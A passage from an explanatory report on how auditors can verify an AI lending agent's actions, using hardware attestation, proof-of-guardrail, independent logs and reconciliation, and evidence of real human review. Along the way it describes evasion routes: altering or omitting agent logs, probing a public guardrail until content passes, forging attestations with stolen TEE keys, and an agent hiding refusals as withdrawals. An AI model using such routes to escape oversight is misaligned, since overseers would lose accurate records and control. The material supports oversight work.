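where *x* is the request, including the letter's unique number and the hash of its text, and *r* is the gateway's decision. H and ‖ have the same meaning as in the hash chain. The hardware signs *d* together with the measurement. An auditor who has *x* and *r* can recompute *d*. If it matches, the measured code made this decision on this letter, provided the code puts only its real inputs and outputs into *d*. The auditor can check that in the source. Without the letter's number, the lender could reuse a statement about one letter for another with identical text.

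The lender can get most of this protection with less overhead, without a hardware signature for every letter. When the gateway starts, it can generate a signing key inside the TEE and have the hardware attest to the code and the matching public key together. The gateway then signs each receipt with the signing key. A replacement program can't use that key if the approved code never lets it leave the TEE.

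However, if the regulator asks in June about letters sent in March, it is too late to send a challenge. Somebody outside the lender must have sent challenges in March, and the lender must have kept the answers.

The witness that holds the lender's hourly checkpoints could do this. At the start of each hour it would publish a new unpredictable value, which Birkholz and colleagues call an epoch ID, and the gateway would include the latest one in every receipt. A receipt with the 10:00 value must have been signed after 10:00, and if the 11:00 checkpoint covers that receipt, it existed by 11:00. Receipts need these limits because many TEEs have no trustworthy clock, as Birkholz and colleagues warn. A timestamp of 10:02:15 may come from outside the TEE, where the lender's administrators can set the server's clock.

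### Check the program after it starts

A start-up check also normally fails to detect an intruder who takes over the gateway while it is running, because the check measures the program as it was loaded. Attesting to every letter doesn't solve this, because each attestation repeats the start-up measurement.

Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, propose repeated checks instead. Their draft, which the research organisation MITRE wrote with two companies and put out for public comment in mid-2026, divides the evidence into three layers:

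- **Platform:** whether the TEE is genuine and its firmware is a known good version.
- **Image:** whether the application is the approved one.
- **Runtime:** whether the operating system's core and the running programs are still in their expected state.

At set intervals, a component called the appraiser compares each layer with its expected values and returns "pass", "alert" or "fail". The organisation can respond automatically, for example by cutting off access to keys. The lender could have its dispatch system stop accepting the gateway's receipts after a "fail". The lender would then re-examine every letter sent since the last "pass", because the check doesn't show when the problem began.

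The appraiser runs inside the protected area or right next to it, and only its signed results leave the machine, because the raw evidence could expose private data and may be gigabytes in size. But an auditor who receives only a "pass" can't repeat the check, so the appraiser's own code also needs to be measured and reviewed.

Operators can start with the platform layer and add the others later, so if a supplier advertises "continuous attestation", the lender should ask which layers it covers. Checking the platform every five minutes would still miss an intruder who had taken over the gateway.

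### Proof-of-guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests that a control ran on each of an agent's replies. It is meant for cases where a developer offers an agent online and claims that a guardrail checks it, but may have skipped or altered the guardrail. Users can't inspect the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

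The design puts a public "wrapper" program in a TEE. The wrapper contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures both. The developer then loads the private agent, and the wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and any tool calls through the guardrail. For each reply, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the user's input and the reply. Anyone can check the result offline with the published code and the TEE supplier's public key.

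Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Sahara AI, tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages. It ran on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

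To test whether verification would catch tampering, they altered a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the reply shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. These tests show that the hashes and signatures work, but none had the agent try to bypass the guardrail from inside the TEE.

The TEE slowed everything down:

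| Step | Ordinary server | TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Reply in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Reply in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |
| Creating the attestation | – | 98 ms | – |

The times varied widely from one reply to the next, so the percentages are rough. Checking an attestation took about 5 milliseconds.

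The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one at $0.0104. This is mainly because Nitro Enclaves needs the guardrail's whole operating environment in memory, so Jin and colleagues had to rent a larger machine. Over March, that comes to about $143 instead of $8, a difference that a lender with 40,000 applications a month would hardly notice.

### What a valid proof leaves open

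The attestation covers only code inside the TEE. In these tests, GPT-5.1 ran outside it, and so did Llama Guard 3, which the wrapper reached through a commercial service called OpenRouter. A valid attestation shows that the measured code sent the text out for a safety check and handled the answer as programmed. The code can confirm that it connected to the genuine service, but not which model the service used. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

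The developer's agent is also outside the measurement, because it has to stay private. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text instructions, which can't run by themselves. That would exclude agents with custom code.

A guardrail can provably run and still miss unsafe content. On a set of real user conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe, which gives an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. So nearly half of the unsafe messages could have come with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked them. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test messages against it in private until one gets through. Jin and colleagues write that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail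 as proof of safety.

The lender's gate avoids some of these problems. It is a short program that checks for a valid review, so it needs no outside model and doesn't judge meaning. The agent can run on a different machine and send its requests to the gate. But even when its code is attested, the gate will approve a letter if someone enters a false review, and the attestation doesn't cover letters that never reach the gate.

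### Link a decision to an audited model

Proof-of-guardrail provides no information about the agent's own model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that a particular reply came from a model that has undergone a particular audit. The auditor and the model's owner each load their material into a TEE in encrypted form, so neither has to show it to the other. The TEE runs the audit and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, test code and test data. When somebody later uses the model in a TEE, each reply comes with a statement linking the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply.

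With this method, an auditor could test the lender's model for discrimination once, and every later refusal could include evidence that the tested model produced it. An applicant who received an absurd refusal could use the statement to show the regulator that the audit had missed something. Each new version of the model would need a new audit, because its hash would be different.

The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit, on Nitro Enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) outside a TEE. At that rate, a 300-token refusal letter would take nearly three minutes. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as an ordinary server with the same number of processor cores. By the paper's own prices, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, but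 that figure is for ordinary processors without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a GPU with its own TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

The larger obstacle for most deployers is that the model itself must run inside the TEE. A lender that rents access to a commercial model doesn't have its files, so only the company that runs the model could provide this evidence.

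### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* can replace the trusted hardware with mathematics. The company running a model first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one model without revealing the model's contents. With each output, the company produces a proof that the committed model computed that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or trusting a chip maker.

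The difficulty is that the proofs take a long time to produce. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) surveys the published results. One system needed up to 15 minutes to prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) on a 2,048-token text. Another needed 150 seconds to prove each token from a model with 8 billion parameters.

If proving each of the lender's 9,000 monthly refusals took 15 minutes, three machines running day and night could produce the proofs. At 150 seconds per token, proving a 300-token letter would take 12.5 hours, and the lender would need about 150 machines. Both estimates are for models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they leave out the bank statements the agent has to read.

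Proofs are getting faster. For a 512-token run through a 13-billion-parameter model, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, took 130.6 seconds to prove the parts of the computation it covers. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by layer, which keeps each proof to a few kilobytes, although the published timings are for narrow models. *Beyond Training* (2026) still rates the technique as needing research and development. None of the four suppliers it examined sells such proofs, and for the leading models the overhead is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

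A proof about the lender's gate should take far less computation, because the gate itself does very little. It would show that the rule allows the letter given the review record, without anyone having to trust the server.

### When the lender owns the machine

Attestation was designed mainly for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want to trust its administrators, but it still requires trusting whoever has physical access to the machine. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's design assumes that the cloud company's software is hostile but that the company won't physically tamper with the running hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's association, also says that TEEs don't provide blanket protection against physical attacks.

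If the lender runs the gateway on a server in its own basement, the design relies on trusting the lender, which is the party under audit. Researchers have shown that this is a practical problem through the four attacks in the table, which target Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main TEE technologies for servers.

| Attack | What it compromised | Access it needed | How the makers responded |
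|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | A signing key for Intel SGX, so that forged attestations passed Intel's checks | Physical access, under 45 minutes, less than $1,000 of equipment | Intel considers such attacks out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Secrets in memory that a TEE should protect | Physical access and a low-cost device | Intel and AMD exclude active tampering with memory hardware from what they protect against |
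| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Signing keys for Intel SGX and TDX, secrets under AMD SEV-SNP, and the assurance that NVIDIA's GPU attestation gives | Physical access, about 15 minutes, less than $1,000 of equipment | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope, and Intel says a processor update can't fix it |
| AMD Milan attack, 2026 | The root secret of AMD's first SEV-SNP chips, so that attestations could be forged for any firmware version | No physical access, but full control of the host's software and firmware | AMD published a notice about the first of two flaws and said the second needed no action |

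The times for WireTap and TEE.fail, and the makers' positions on them, come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the Intel keys from machines whose status was "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust. They could then run programs with no protection and still pass attestation. Even a verifier that checked for the latest updates would have accepted the forged attestations.

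The Milan attack is narrower but doesn't require anyone to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates it on AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors. AMD designed SEV-SNP to stop attackers from using a flaw in old firmware to pose as new firmware, but this attack defeats that protection on those chips. AMD replied, correctly, that an attacker would first have to exploit a flaw it had already disclosed. Even so, a verifier can't tell whether a report from one of these chips is real. The regulator should not rely on these chips where the lender, or an intruder, could control the host.

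If the lender is merely careless, attestation remains a good way to catch an update that silently replaced the gateway. An intruder working over the internet can't carry out the three physical attacks. But if the lender is under suspicion and has possession of the server, attestation alone can't prove which code ran.

Even then, forging an attestation may take more effort than it's worth. A lender that wanted to get 60 letters past the gate could have somebody enter 60 false reviews, and the genuine gateway would accept them. The regulator shouldn't spend so much effort on the chip that it neglects the review records.

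### Put the machine in other hands

The simplest remedy is to have a third party host the gateway. The lender would supply the program, and a cloud company would keep the hardware in a guarded building. The lender would then need the cloud company's help to tamper with the chip. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large provider has little reason to help, since its reputation is worth more than anything it could gain from an attack. This assumption is reasonable for a dispute about refusal letters, but weaker if a government could compel the provider to cooperate.

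A hosting contract isn't enough, because standard attestation identifies the code and the type of chip but not the machine's location. The lender could rent a server in a data centre but present attestations from a compromised server in its basement. The Ritual employee's essay compares the three largest cloud companies' attestations. AWS signs Nitro attestations itself, and Microsoft's Azure adds a signature showing that the machine is in its cloud. When the essay appeared, Google's ordinary Intel and AMD machines had no such signature, although the company was reportedly working on one.

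Nitro doesn't encrypt memory or isolate programs with the processor features that Intel and AMD provide, so a Nitro attestation relies entirely on AWS. This isn't a serious weakness here because the suspect is the lender rather than AWS.

Several projects try to add the missing evidence of location:

- The design by Rezabek and colleagues combines the chip maker's attestation with a statement from a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified, and checks that both describe the same machine. They built it on Google's cloud with Intel TDX.
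- The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate effort with the same name, keeps a shared register of which chips are in which facilities. According to the same essay, only its first level was operating, in which people go and inspect the hardware. The public couldn't yet search the register.
- TEE Anchor, which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes, lets any organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it manages. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation, so a report from another machine fails even if somebody forged it with that machine's stolen key.
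- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in a similar way but only for Intel chips. Intel now ships them with its attestation software.

TEE Anchor is the easiest of these to adopt. Its operations took about 5 to 8 milliseconds in tests, and it works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator. However, it assumes that the organisation signing the certificates protects its own machines. A certificate signed by the lender therefore couldn't prove which code the lender ran, so the signature has to come from the hosting company, or perhaps from an auditor who has sealed the server and inspects the seals.

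Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on hardware from more than one maker, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. The lender's dispatch system could require matching approvals from two gateways on different makers' chips. A single flaw like the one in Milan would then not be enough to forge an approval. But if the lender kept both servers in its basement, it could attack both.

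### When somebody has stolen a key

Once a chip's key is known to be compromised, the chip's maker can revoke the key, and verifiers will then reject new statements from that chip. Sakurai warns that revocation can take time because somebody has to report the problem and the maker has to act on it. An organisation that signs its own certificates can withdraw one immediately. In Sakurai's tests, checking the list of withdrawn certificates added less than a millisecond.

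A stolen key is revoked only after someone notices the theft, and the keys in the TEE.fail research came from machines that were still fully trusted. If the lender owns the server, the lender would also be expected to report the theft. The regulator therefore can't treat the lack of a revocation as evidence that the key is safe.

Revocation also casts doubt on old statements. Suppose the maker revokes the gateway's key in June because someone stole it. The thief could have signed new statements about letters from March, and those would look just like the originals. As with receipts, the auditor can still rely on statements that a checkpoint covered before the theft. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the auditor can't use the attestations to settle the March claim and needs records from other systems.

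## Test whether any action is missing

The lender's gateway could run the approved code, sign every receipt and send every checkpoint on time, and still have no record of a letter sent by another route. To find such letters, an auditor needs a *second writer*, a party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. The auditor can then check each record for entries missing from the other, which is called *reconciliation*.

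### Why a signed log can't prove that it is complete

Suppose the agent sent three refusal letters one morning. Reviewers approved two, but nobody reviewed the third, and the agent's software didn't log it. The log has two entries, both with valid approvals, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell whether the agent sent two letters or three.

Zhao turns this into a proof. Let *w* stand for one possible history of a month, with every letter, review and record in it, and let *R*(*w*) be the records the auditor reads. The auditor applies a decision rule *f* to those records and gets a verdict. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The argument then has four steps:

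1. Take any history *w* in which the claim is true.
2. Add one unreviewed refusal letter, which the audited party leaves out of its log. Call this history *w*′. The claim is false in *w*′.
3. If no other record changes either, then *R*(*w*) = *R*(*w*′), and *f* has to return the same verdict for both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong for *w*′, and "contradicted" would be wrong for *w*. A sound rule can only return "undecidable".

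Signatures do not help distinguish *w* from *w*′. The lender computes its signatures, hash chain and checkpoints from the entries in its log, which are identical in both, so the log passes the same checks.

The argument fails only if sending the extra letter changes some record and the audited party can't prevent that change. A dispatch log that another team keeps could be such a record. Zhao applies the same reasoning to approvals. If only the agent's software records that a person approved a letter, the same records could exist even if nobody did. The review log therefore needs an independent writer too.

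### When the second writer is also wrong

Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The independent writer must accurately record whatever passes through it, and the audited party must be unable to alter or forge the writer's records. Real independent writers often don't meet these requirements.

If the dispatch system sometimes loses entries, a perfect match no longer supports the claim, because the lost entries could be for letters that nobody reviewed. False entries cause the opposite error. If the system labels a request for more documents as a refusal, the auditor will look for a review that wasn't required. A copy of the letter would show that it wasn't a refusal.

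Comparing the two records can fail to reveal a missing action if both have the same source. Suppose the dispatch team builds its log each night from the agent's database. Any action missing from the database will be missing from both records, so they will still match.

If the deployer controls the second writer, that writer's record counts as the deployer's own and the proof applies again. The lender could delete the entries for an unreviewed letter from both the agent log and the dispatch log, and the remaining entries would still agree. Agreement between the lender's logs therefore can't show that no letter is missing when the lender itself, and not just its agent, is under suspicion.

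An honest and accurate second writer may not be enough, because Zhao proves that independent coverage is necessary, not that it is sufficient. To support the claim, the auditor also needs a reason to believe that every in-scope letter reached the second writer.

### What Hearsay measured

Dai and colleagues measured how much a second writer helps. They released their benchmark, Hearsay, in September 2026 and added more runs in November. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, using models from three companies. In their earlier audit of sixteen frameworks, three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote that too, so an outsider could not check any of the sixteen.

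The researchers made one change to each of several copies of the records, either removing an entry, changing an entry or adding something that never happened. They revised their method until a strong model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side could no longer reliably tell which was altered. Three models then read one copy at a time, in separate sessions, and judged whether it had been altered.

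The second record was a ledger kept outside the harness. It logged the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's record. Material only in the ledger pointed to an omission, and material only in the harness's record pointed to a fabrication or a rewrite.

| Method | Altered records found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
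|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 reading the record | 49% of 115 | 5% of 115 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro reading the record | 49% of 115 | 20% of 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the record | 85% of 115 | 42% of 115 |
| Ledger comparison, some exceptions added after seeing the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Ledger comparison, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. The models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quoted evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

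The last row is the fairest test of the ledger, because the researchers committed to the rules before any of those records existed. In the preceding test, they added exceptions for harmless differences after reading some of the records. With only the exceptions named in advance, the comparison would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The rules could still flag mismatches. When the program compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, it flagged every one.

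The comparison also caught all 28 of the deliberately false records described earlier, every one of which had passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

The SWE-agent records described earlier lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model made in the last set of runs, although nobody had tampered with the records. The comparison flagged 15 of the 19 affected runs and missed the other four.

An attacker who knows the rules can get false entries past the comparison. The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it try to slip 100 false entries through. The comparison caught all 65 entries with new text. The other 35 repeated something the model under test had said, and all passed because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the text. A repaired rule stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but also raised some false alarms.

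A harness could also deceive the model, causing the model's messages to add false information to the ledger. In 11 runs, a modified harness told the model that a failed test had passed. The ledger's record of messages contained the false result, but its separate record of how each process ended revealed the deception in all 11 runs. This is a reason for the lender to record both the agent's messages and what the dispatch system did.

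The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a single organisation ran them all. The comparison doesn't check the prompts a harness writes, and it can miss a change to the last tool result in a run, because that result never goes back to the model. It also depends on the ledger's keeper being honest. The researchers could partly test this because the model's supplier had kept its own copies of all 708 calls in the last set of runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly.

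### Reconcile the lender's letters

Suppose the lender checks the first 20 days of April, after the failure in March. The dispatch log contains 6,012 refusal letters. The agent log contains 6,000 refusals, leaving aside those that reviewers overturned or haven't reached yet. The auditor goes through five steps:

1. Select letters by the date of sending, and include agent decisions from late March whose letters went out in April.
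2. Remove the planted test letters, using the tester's list.
3. Match each letter to the agent log and the review log by its unique number.
4. For each match, check that the review came before the letter, that the reviewer had authority, and that the letter's hash is the one the reviewer approved.
5. Repeat the match in the other direction, starting from the agent log and then the review log.

The fourth step is necessary because an entry can exist but lack information needed to use it. Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of relevant actions that appear in a record and the share of necessary fields that survive for each action. A review entry without the letter's hash would count towards the lender's coverage but couldn't show which letter the reviewer saw.

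All 6,000 refusals in the agent log match a letter, which leaves 12 letters that the agent log doesn't contain. The match with the review log finds 22 letters without a valid approval:

| Finding | Letters | Possible causes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry in the agent log and no review | 12 | The agent sent them from a script, its log lost entries, or an employee refused the application | The dispatch system's record of which program requested the letter |
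| An agent decision but no review | 7 | The letter avoided the queue, or the review log lost an entry | The review system's outage and backup records |
| A review of a different version | 3 | Somebody edited the letter after the review, or a template added text | The approved draft and the letter as sent |

If the review log is complete, the 10 letters in the last two rows contradict the claim that every refusal complied with the policy. The auditor can't tell whether the 12 letters in the top row contradict it until they know who decided those applications, because the claim covers only the agent's decisions. If the lender has put a gate in the dispatch system, the lender also needs to explain how all 22 letters got past it.

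Comparing totals would not have been enough, because errors could cancel out. The dispatch log has 12 more letters than the agent log has refusals. If five logged refusals had never led to a letter, 17 of the letters sent would have no matching refusal in the agent log, and the totals would still differ by 12.

Matching entries in the agent log to the dispatch log also matters to applicants. A refusal without a letter may mean an applicant is still waiting for an answer. A review without a letter may mean the same, or it may be a false entry that somebody made to improve the figures.

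The auditor should keep the original list of 22 even after explaining some of them. Otherwise, the lender could remove awkward cases by labeling them "timing differences", and nobody could check whether the label was right.

### Why a sample isn't enough

An auditor might prefer to check a random sample of 300 letters. The chance that the sample contains none of the 22 is

C(5,990, 300) / C(6,012, 300) ≈ 0.32

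where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from *n*. As a rough check, each of the 22 letters has about a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, and 0.95²² is also about 0.32. So the sample has about a 68% chance of including at least one unreviewed letter, and nearly one auditor in three would find nothing wrong.

A clean sample can also miss many failures. If a share *p* of all letters had no valid review, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. After a clean sample of 300, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Among 6,012 letters, nearly 60 could still lack a valid review, about as many as went out unreviewed on that Sunday in March. The same arithmetic applies to Hearsay, where finding no false alarms in 84 records is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.5%.

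The chance of catching an unreviewed letter rises slowly with sample size. The auditor would need to sample about 765 letters for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 22. If only one unreviewed letter existed, the auditor would need to sample 5,712 for the same chance.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, accepts some uncertainty because checking everything usually costs too much. It suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a control might tolerate deviations in 5% of cases, or possibly fewer. For the lender, 5% would be about 300 letters. The standard is for financial audits, where a missing approval doesn't necessarily make the accounts wrong, but every missing review breaks the lender's rule. A computer can match all 6,012 letters in seconds, so cost is no reason to sample.

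The source of the sample also matters. *AS 2315* warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor should start from shipping documents. At the lender, a sample from the agent log could never include the 12 letters missing from it. A sample of 300 from that log would have about a 40% chance of including any of the other ten. A sample from the review log, however large, would include none of the seven letters that had no review.

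Sampling remains useful for questions that software can't answer by matching fields, such as whether the reviewers' written reasons make sense.

### What sequence numbers can reveal

A gap in the gateway's receipt numbers shows that a receipt is missing. But a letter that never reached the gateway has no receipt number, so it leaves no gap.

The number should therefore come from the system that carries out the action. If the dispatch system prints a consecutive number on every letter, an applicant's letter with no number, or with another letter's number, would show that it was sent some other way. The lender needs a rule for restarts and for running several servers, since two servers that both start at 1 would produce duplicates even when every letter went through the system. The lender also needs to record numbers that the system reserved but never used.

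*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims that its evidence records are "complete by construction" and linked by identifiers, so that an auditor can work out exactly which ones are missing. This can work for decisions that pass through the architecture. If a surviving dispatch record refers to review 8,204 and that review is missing, the auditor knows what to ask for. But if somebody sent a letter entirely outside the system, no record would refer to it, and the auditor could not detect it this way.

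### Choose a second writer

Zhao recommends that each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action and reconcile the records routinely. The lender has several candidates:

| Second writer | What it can record | What it can't show | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch system, run by another team | Each letter's number, type, hash and time | Letters sent by another route | The lender |
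| Company that runs the language model | The agent's requests and the model's replies | Whether a letter went out | That company |
| Credit bureau | Each enquiry about an applicant | Whether the lender refused the application | The bureau |
| Postal contractor | The number and code on each envelope | What the envelope contained | The contractor |
| Applicants | The letter they received | Whether anyone reviewed it | The applicant |

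The dispatch system is the best choice for routine checks because it has the fields the lender needs and the agent can't write to it. A regulator that distrusts the lender should compare the dispatch log with the postal contractor's envelope codes and write directly to a sample of applicants. These outside parties can establish how many letters needed a review, but they can't confirm that any review took place.

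The model company's copies may be less complete than they were in the main Hearsay tests. When Dai and colleagues later ran two more harnesses, which received the model's replies piece by piece, the company returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Before relying on the copies, the lender should check whether it can retrieve them and how long the company keeps them.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a general way to produce outside records. Each service that an agent calls would sign a receipt for the request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge a receipt without the service's key. In tests, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds. The obstacle is that services gain nothing from issuing receipts, and Figuera puts adoption at zero in 2026. A large lender could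 require receipts in its contracts.

A service might also collude with the lender. Figuera proposes using several services as a partial remedy, because a real action that involves all of them should leave a receipt with each. For a refusal, the auditor could check that the credit bureau and the postal contractor both have a matching entry.

Receipts can also go missing between the service and the auditor. A log that holds twenty receipts but returns only ten still passes every signature check, because those ten are valid. Figuera suggests that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, that the owner download and search the whole log, or that services send receipts to several logs. The lender's postal contractor could more simply sign a daily total of the envelopes it accepted.

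A second record creates another store of personal data, so Zhao would limit it to the fields the decision rule needs. The postal contractor can match an envelope by its code without learning that the lender refused the applicant.

### Actions that leave no outside trace

A second writer works well for letters because they leave the building, but other actions stay inside it. The agent might read a bank statement it had no reason to open, or change an applicant's income in the lender's own database. Figuera acknowledges that if an agent calls no outside service, its owner can't distinguish an idle agent from one acting unobserved. Regular "heartbeat" receipts, which Figuera has only sketched, might show that an agent had gone silent, but not what it did between receipts.

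The lender can make some of these actions traceable by restricting the agent's access. In the last set of Hearsay runs, the harness could connect to the network only through the program that recorded its traffic, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The lender could likewise have another team run a service that holds the bank statements and logs every document the agent opens. Such a recorder has to cover every route the agent could use. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, reports gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its own agents.

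Some refusals never produce a letter. The agent could mark an application as "withdrawn" when it should have refused it, and the reconciliation would then omit that application, which would never be reviewed. To catch this, the auditor has to start from the applications that arrived, which the lender's website can record before they reach the agent. Each application should have an outcome or still be open, and each withdrawal should match a message from the applicant. If the website keeps no such record, the lender can still make its claim about the letters it sent, but not about everyone it turned down.

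## Show that a person really reviewed the action

Reconciliation can show that every refusal letter has a matching entry in the review log. But the entry looks the same whether the reviewer studied the application for ten minutes or clicked "uphold" without opening it. To tell these apart, an auditor needs evidence of four separate facts:

| Fact | Records that can show it | Where the records stop |
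|---|---|---|
| **Assignment:** a named person was responsible for reviewing this refusal | Staff rota, written appointment, the queue's assignment entry | Whether that person did the review |
| **Approval:** that person approved this exact letter before it went out | A grant from a separate system, signed with the reviewer's own key | What the person read or understood |
| **Ability to refuse:** the person had the time, information and authority to overturn the refusal | Working hours, documents opened, written authority, earlier refusals the person overturned | Whether a manager discouraged overturning |
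| **Judgement:** the person weighed the case | Written reasons, planted errors, blind second reviews | Any single case, since tests show only how reviewers usually perform |

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer must understand enough to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. They warn that a badly designed process makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

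A job description shows only what authority a reviewer is supposed to have. A loan offer made after the reviewer overturned a refusal is better evidence that they have that authority in practice. If a manager reinstated every refusal that reviewers overturned, the reviewers would have no real authority, and the lender's decision records should show this.

### Replace the click with a grant

As the email case showed, a click that the agent's own software records is weak evidence of approval. That software also controls what the reviewer sees, so it could display a summary of one letter and send another.

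*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes a stronger arrangement. An IETF working group adopted the draft, known as AIMS (for "agent identity management system"), in September 2026. Under AIMS, the agent must obtain a grant from a separate authorization server, which can ask the person directly, for example through an app on their phone. A confirmation in the agent's interface is not enough to authorise an action. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials.

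For the lender, an approval could work like this:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for permission to send a refusal, giving the application number and the hash of the letter.
2. The server notifies the assigned reviewer, who opens the application and the letter in the review system. The agent controls neither screen.
3. The reviewer decides, then unlocks a secret key on their own device with a fingerprint or PIN. The device signs the letter's hash, the decision and a random number from the server.
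4. The server checks the signature and issues a grant for that letter only, with an expiry time.
5. The dispatch system computes the hash of the letter it is about to print, and prints it only if the grant matches.

AIMS recommends that people sign in with a passkey, which is a device key of this kind. But an ordinary passkey sign-in proves only that someone unlocked the device, so the lender has to make sure the signature also covers the letter.

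Zhao extends the earlier proof about missing entries to the details of an approval. Suppose the authorization server recorded that a reviewer approved "a refusal for application 20,417" but didn't record the letter's hash. If the agent had changed the reasons after the reviewer approved a draft, the server's record would look the same. The record therefore can't show that a person approved the exact letter.

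AIMS itself has this gap. Zhao points out that its minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that the existing method for asking a user doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation mid-task.

The proof assumes that the owner of an account made the approvals recorded under it. Device keys make this more likely, but a reviewer could still give a colleague the phone and PIN. A dishonest lender could also register a key for a reviewer who doesn't exist. An auditor should compare the list of registered keys with the payroll and ask a few reviewers to confirm their own approvals.

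### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Even a perfect grant can't show that the reviewer had enough time to review the action. The best-known dispute over review time involves the US health insurer Cigna. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checked each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna would cover it. According to former employees, company doctors then signed off on rejecting the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. One said that signing off on 50 took ten seconds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

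One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim. Cigna also gave its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews took place after patients had received care. In court, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

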